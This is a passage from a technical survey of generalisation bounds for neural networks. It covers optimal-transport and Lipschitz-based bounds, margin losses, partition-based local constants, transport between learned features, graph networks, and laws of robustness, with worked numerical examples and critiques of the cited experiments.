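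The bound of Viallard and colleagues also holds for all posteriors at once, so one can minimise it over rescalings in the same way, provided $G$ covers the rescaled weights. A more thorough approach describes the network by quantities that rescaling cannot change. Rouchouse and colleagues use the product of the weights along each path from input to output, together with the sign of every weight. Relative entropy cannot increase under such a change of description, but $W_1$ can. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the weights $(3, 3)$ and $(0, 0)$ of the one-unit network are 6 apart. In the new description, the path products are 9 and 0 and both signs differ by 1, so the distance is 11.

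A smaller Lipschitz constant may compensate for the longer distance. Known bounds on the constant in the path description are still large, though provably tighter than the product of layer norms. They currently hold only between networks whose weights have the same signs. Rouchouse and colleagues leave open how to extend them to sign changes and how to compute the distances in high dimensions.

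## Lipschitz constants and transport costs of trained networks

The basic bound $L\,W_1(P, P_n)$ and many of the sharper ones contain the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss. Nguwi and Privault bound $L$ using the weight norms, but their bound is far too large in their own simulation. Other researchers have measured slopes and transport distances in trained networks. These slopes are with respect to the data, unlike the Lipschitz constants in the bounds on distributions over models, which are with respect to the weights.

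### Margin losses

A classifier's error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz for any finite $L$. The usual remedy is to use the score behind the prediction. Let the labels be $-1$ and $+1$, and let the network predict the sign of a score $f(x)$. The margin of a data point is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The ramp loss with width $\gamma > 0$ is

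$$\ell_\gamma(x, y) = \min\Bigl\{1,\; \max\bigl\{0,\; 1 - \tfrac{y f(x)}{\gamma}\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

The ramp loss is 1 for every wrong prediction, decreases linearly as the margin grows from 0 to $\gamma$, and is 0 from there on. It is never below the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on its risk also bounds the error rate.

If $f$ is $L_f$-Lipschitz in the input, the ramp loss is $L_f/\gamma$-Lipschitz for each label. A wider ramp (larger $\gamma$) lowers this constant but gives a positive loss to more training points that the network classifies correctly with a small margin.

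Multiplying $f$ by 10 multiplies $L_f$ and every margin by 10 without changing any prediction, so only the ratio $L_f/\gamma$ matters. A point with margin $\gamma$ lies at least $\gamma/L_f$ from the decision boundary. If two training points with opposite labels are a distance $s$ apart and both have margin $\gamma$, then $L_f/\gamma$ is at least $2/s$. So when classes nearly touch, either $L_f/\gamma$ is large or the ramp loss on the training set is positive.

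### Why the product of layer norms is too large

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most the norm of the matrix, and a ReLU activation never stretches them. The product of the layer norms is therefore an upper bound on $L_f$. $L_f$ equals this bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each matrix has norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For ten such pairs, the product of the norms is $10^{20}$ and the Lipschitz constant is still 1. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) cites a norm-based constant of order $10^{40}$ for VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of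 weights, which is a factor of about 130 per layer.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for all networks. The largest gradient norm at the training points is easy to compute, but it is only a lower bound on the constant, so a generalisation bound that uses it may be too small to hold.

### Local constants on a partition

A network can be steep near its decision boundary and almost flat elsewhere. Hou, Kassraie and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport*, exploit this by cutting the input space into $k$ parts before seeing the data. Part $j$ has diameter $D_j$ and contains $n_j$ training points, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score on that part alone. For classification with two labels and $d$-dimensional inputs, the error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,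 at most the average ramp loss on the training set plus

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{n_j}{n}\,L_j D_j\, n_j^{-1/d} \;+\; \frac{L_f}{\gamma}\,\max_j D_j\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\,\max\bigl\{\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)},\,\sqrt k\bigr\}.$$

The first term comes from applying duality within each part, where the average transport distance between the data and the distribution is of order $D_j n_j^{-1/d}$. The second term covers samples on which this distance is above average. The last term accounts for moving mass between parts that received too many or too few training points.

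The gain from cutting up the space comes from replacing the steepest slope anywhere with an average of local slopes. The exponent does not improve. Dividing a unit cube into $k$ equal cells with $n/k$ points each reduces $D_j$ by a factor of $k^{1/d}$ and increases $n_j^{-1/d}$ by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

Hou and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic problems, with one input for regression and two for classification. They trained fully connected ReLU networks by stochastic gradient descent and found the local constants by evaluating the gradient on a fine grid. Most parts had small constants and a few had much larger ones. The table gives their bounds on the classification error. The last column gives a Rademacher complexity bound for all functions with the same global Lipschitz constant.

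| Training points | Local constants | Global constant | All Lipschitz functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1.45 | 18.4 | 39.5 |
| 10,240 | 0.90 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| 81,920 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 16.7 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound on it is informative only when it is below 1. The local bound falls below 1 at about 10,000 points, and the other two never do. Making the networks 1,000 times larger barely changed the local bound, while weight decay, early stopping and adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) lowered it.

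These results are for two dimensions. Than and colleagues raise two objections to the general bound. First, its second term still contains the global constant $L_f$. Hou and colleagues assume that $L_f$ holds for every network that training might produce, so measuring the slope of one trained network is not enough. Second, the number of parts must grow exponentially with the dimension to keep the parts small. Cutting each of 20 coordinates in half gives about a million parts, and with a million training points the last term is already 1.4.

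The global constant is avoidable. McDiarmid's inequality limits the transport distance within each part whatever the model, and a union bound over the parts then replaces the second term with

$$\frac1\gamma\sum_{j=1}^k\frac{n_j}{n}\,L_jD_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n_j}},$$

up to small changes in $\delta$. The number of parts is the more serious obstacle. In high dimensions, a partition with few enough parts has large ones, and a large part is likely to contain some of the steep region near the decision boundary.

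Than and colleagues propose bounds without a Lipschitz constant. They divide the data space into parts and, for each part that contains training points, measure how much the loss differs between those points and other points in the part. They then average over parts and add a term for the uncertainty in each part's share of the data. The bounds also apply to the 0-1 loss. Than and colleagues evaluate them on 20 public networks trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, with 10,000 parts and $\delta = 0.01$.

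The bounds were between 1.33 and 1.53 when computed from the largest difference in each part, between 0.55 and 0.92 from the average difference, and between 0.44 and 0.63 from the average loss. But the averages came from 50,000 validation images, which Than and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The best network had a validation error of 15.9%. If nobody used those images to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error rate by 16.6%, whereas the bound from local averages is 44.4%. The bounds below 1 therefore depend on held-out data, which give a much better bound when used directly.

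### Transport between two samples of learned features

A network's features, the vectors it computes at an inner layer, may be much easier to transport than its inputs. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) divides a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into features, and a classifier, which acts on the features. With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

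For each class $c$, let $p_c$ be its probability and $n_c$ its number of training points. Let $V_c$ be the average $W_1$ distance between two independent samples of $n_c$ feature vectors from that class, and let $L_c$ be the Lipschitz constant of the margin in the features. For a fixed encoder, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \bigl(\text{share of training margins} \le \gamma\bigr) + \sum_c p_c\,\frac{L_c}{\gamma}\,V_c + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

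The proof starts like that of a Rademacher bound, by comparing the training sample with a second, independent one, but it then applies duality to the two samples instead of attaching random signs. $V_c$ has the advantage that one can estimate it by splitting the training points of a class into two random halves and computing the distance between them.

The bound still depends on the dimension, because $V_c$ lies between one and two times the average distance from a single sample to its distribution. Suppose two classes have Gaussian features in 100 dimensions, with unit variance in every direction and centres 10 apart, and that each has a million training points. A linear score with slope 1 misclassifies about one point in 3.5 million. But $V_c$ is above 5.3, so the transport term falls below 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds 5.3. At such values, more than half of the training margins are below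 $\gamma$, so the bound exceeds 1 for every $\gamma$.

Chuang and colleagues divided each trained network's margins by an estimate of $L_c V_c$ averaged over the classes, and tested whether the median of these normalised margins predicts the generalisation gap. They did not report values of the bound itself for trained networks. They estimated $L_c$ from the largest gradient at the training points, because an upper bound from layer norms predicted the gap poorly. For another version, which first divides each margin by the local gradient, they set the Lipschitz constant to 1.

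The test used eight collections of trained networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The networks in a collection share a dataset and an architecture type but differ in settings such as depth and width. The score measures how much information a quantity carries about the generalisation gap when those settings are held fixed. Versions of the new measure scored highest on six of the eight collections, although no single version did so on more than three. On one collection trained on CIFAR-10, the best version scored 40.9, compared with 5.3 for margins divided by layer norms. Dividing by the variance of the features instead of a transport distance gave 38.2, so transport contributed little there.

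They also trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but their generalisation gaps were 12.9% and 89.7% respectively. Margins normalised by transport distance clearly separated the two networks, while unnormalised margins hardly did.

All of this evidence is correlational. A measure can rank networks well even if the bound behind it is far above 1, because multiplying all its values by 1,000 would not change the ranking. The theorem also requires an encoder that does not depend on the sample, but these encoders were learned from the same training data. If an encoder mapped all the training images in each class to a single point, the estimate of $V_c$ would be zero, regardless of how the encoder mapped new images.

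### Graph networks

A graph network is trained on data points that are connected to each other. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and the task may be to predict a paper's subject from its own words and those of the papers it is linked to. Each layer of the graph network averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the features of different nodes are not independent.

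*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole graph as fixed and treats only the choice of labelled nodes as random. Its bound on the test error has the same form as that of Chuang and colleagues. For each class, the bound multiplies the average $W_1$ distance between the features of training and test nodes, taken over random splits of the same graph, by the steepest slope of the margin between pairs of nodes. Since there are finitely many pairs, one can compute this slope exactly if the labels are known.

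The theorem is stated for all encoders in a class at once, but it cannot hold for an unrestricted class. Take 10,000 nodes in two equal classes and split them in half for training and testing. Suppose the encoder puts every training node at the location for its own class and every test node at the location for the other class. The training error is 0 and the test error is 100%. A new random split divides the nodes at each location almost evenly, so the transport distance is small, and the bound with $\delta = 0.01$ allows a gap of only about 0.07. As before, the encoder must be independent of the split, or the class of encoders must be restricted.

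The experiments covered nine graphs and five architectures, with 18 combinations of depth and classifier for each graph-architecture pair. Park and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the transport bound and the generalisation gap, which is 1 when the networks have the same order under both. When the bound was computed using only training labels, the correlation was positive for 44 of the 45 pairs and reached 0.98, though one common architecture had correlations as low as 0.09. For a PAC-Bayes bound, the correlation was negative for 33 pairs. On ten image-classification settings, the transport bound had correlations between 0.57 and 0.93. These correlations measure ranking, and the main experiments do not establish that the bound is below 1.

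The bound also suggests why adding layers has mixed effects. Repeated averaging over neighbours pulls nodes of the same class together, which reduces the transport distance, but it also pulls different classes together, which reduces the margin. Adding a smoothed version of the transport term to the training loss raised test accuracy in 32 of 36 combinations of graph and architecture, by up to 8.6 percentage points. The transport term can therefore be useful in training even without a numerical guarantee.

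### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a network that fits noise in its training labels cannot have a small Lipschitz constant. Their lower bound on the constant depends on the number of parameters.

Their main assumption is isoperimetry. A distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies it with constant $c$ if, for every bounded $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ and every $t \ge 0$,

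$$\Pr\bigl(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Bigr).$$

A transport-cost inequality $T_1(\tau)$ gives such tails with $c = d\tau/2$, so $c$ stays constant only if $\tau$ is of order $1/d$. A Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, whose points have length about 1, satisfies this with $c = 1$. Lipschitz functions of such data are nearly constant in high dimensions, which makes the risk of a fixed model easy to estimate but noisy labels hard to fit.

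Suppose the labels are random signs, and an $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ fits all of them exactly. The mean of $f$ is at least 1 away from either $+1$ or $-1$; say it is $+1$. By isoperimetry, $f$ equals $+1$ at a random input with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. It has to do so at about $n/2$ independent inputs, which has probability of order $e^{-nd/(4cL^2)}$ when $d$ is large compared with $L^2$. For a class of $N$ functions, a union bound gives

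$$\Pr(\text{some function fits}) \;\lesssim\; \exp\Bigl(\ln N - \frac{nd}{4cL^2}\Bigr).$$

A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/\ln N$. A class with $p$ bounded parameters has a finite cover with $\ln N$ of order $p$, up to logarithms, which gives

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

MNIST has $n = 60{,}000$ training images with $d = 784$ pixels. For a network with $p = 10^6$ parameters,

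$$\sqrt{\frac{60{,}000 \times 784}{10^6}} = \sqrt{47} \approx 7,$$

for images scaled to a length of about 1. With $p = n$ it would be 28, and bringing it down to 1 takes 47 million parameters.

The full theorem allows an approximate fit. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input. If the mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, the lower limit on $L$ is of order $(\varepsilon/\sigma)\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithms. The proven constants are small. In Bubeck and Sellke's version for finite classes, which has explicit numbers, the factor in front of the square root is $\varepsilon/100$, which reduces the 7 to less than 0.07. The result therefore shows how the limit scales but gives no useful number for MNIST.

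The limit has the right scaling because a construction matches it. For data such as uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere, the inputs are typically at least a distance 1 apart, so a function with a bump around each one can fit any labels with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$. Storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters. With fewer parameters, one can project the data to about $p/n$ dimensions, which brings the points closer together and raises the constant to order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

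No model can have a mean squared risk below the noise level $\sigma^2$, so a model with training error $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ has a generalisation gap of at least $\varepsilon$. Any upper bound on the gap that grows with $L$ therefore gives a lower bound on $L$ for such models. Bubeck and Sellke prove a uniform bound with a leading term of order $L\sqrt{c\ln N/(nd)}$. This term matches the earlier union bound under $T_1$ with $\tau = 2c/d$, and solving the bound for $L$ recovers the law.

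How far the law applies to real images is uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke compare it with experiments on robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after small adversarial changes, but they call the comparison highly speculative. In earlier work on MNIST by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Under the law, the threshold is 1 to 10 million parameters if one replaces the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With an effective dimension of 15, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 0.95 for a million parameters, so the law imposes almost no constraint at that size.

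The noise assumption is also essential. With clean labels, if the true classifier is smooth and belongs to the class, a perfect fit is possible with a small Lipschitz constant. The limit does not apply either if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

### Without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. An $L$-Lipschitz function on the ball has a range of at most $2L$, which gives Gaussian tails but without the factor $d$ in the exponent. The same union bound then gives

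$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}.$$

For the MNIST example, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is 0.24 instead of 7, smaller by the factor $\sqrt d = 28$. The same factor is lost when the diameter of a high-dimensional space is used in place of a dimension-free transport-cost constant. Once a network has more parameters than training points, this version gives only a weak lower bound, but that does not prove that such a network can fit noise smoothly.

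Their second result makes no assumption about parameters at all. The covering bound for all $L$-Lipschitz functions limits the gap to order $L\,n^{-1/d}$ for $d \ge 3$. A model that fits noise has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, so

$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon\, n^{1/d}.$$

The exponent $1/d$ appears again here, in a limit on how smooth a model that fits noise can be. With 60,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is 39 in three dimensions and 1.014 in 784 dimensions. The theorem's constant divides this by more than 700, which makes the limit vacuous in 784 dimensions. The order $n^{1/d}$ is the best possible, because $n$ points can lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and a function with slope of order $n^{1/d}$ can then take any values between $-1$ and $1$ on them.

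Training points are far apart in high dimensions, which makes $W_1(P, P_n)$ large and also makes it easy for a function to memorise the labels while keeping a small Lipschitz constant. A bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore does not prevent memorisation. Under isoperimetry, however, limiting the number of parameters rules out such smooth memorisation.

Wu and colleagues call the growth with $n$ a curse of big data, but the result applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level, and a model trained on more data need not do so.

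### Classifiers

A classifier that outputs only $-1$ or $+1$ has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the constant of its score changes with the scale of the score. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability $S$, the average distance from a data point to the nearest input with a different prediction. For a finite class of $N$ classifiers, under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the decision regions, they bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times

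$$\max\Bigl\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\;\; \frac{\sqrt c}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{nd}},\;\; 2e^{-dS^2/(8c)}\Bigr\},$$

where $S$ is now the smallest stability in the class and $\ln N$ is at least $n$. The factor $1/S$ takes the place of $L$. If the best classifier in the class has error rate $R^* \ge \varepsilon$, then for large enough $n$, with high probability, every classifier with training error at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ satisfies

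$$S < \max\Bigl\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\ln N}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\Bigr\}$$

for some constant $K$. For the MNIST numbers, $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ is 0.15, the inverse of the earlier 7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the first term is about 4.4 even if $K$ is only 1. That exceeds the diameter of the unit ball, so this result too is about scaling.

Class stability does not extend directly to infinite classes. The scores $0.001\tanh(x)$ and $-0.001\tanh(x)$ have almost identical parameters but opposite predictions, so a cover of the parameters does not cover the classifiers. von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average absolute score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. The score cannot reach zero within a distance $|g(x)|/L_g$ of $x$, so this ratio is never larger than $S$. It is the average version of the ratio $\gamma/L_f$ from the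 margin bounds, and it satisfies a law of the same form with $p$ parameters.

They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept those that reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate $S$, they enlarged adversarial perturbations of each image until the prediction changed. Both stability measures rose with width and then levelled off, much like test accuracy, but weight norms did not follow this pattern. Stability also rose with width in convolutional networks and in MNIST networks with threshold activations, which have no Lipschitz constant.

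This agrees with the law but does not test it directly. The law limits how stable classifiers can be if they fit the training data better than any classifier in the class can predict new data. It does not imply that wider networks reach that limit, and the experiments did not add label noise to ensure that its conditions hold. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50%, so the levelling-off may be due to that architecture rather than the data.
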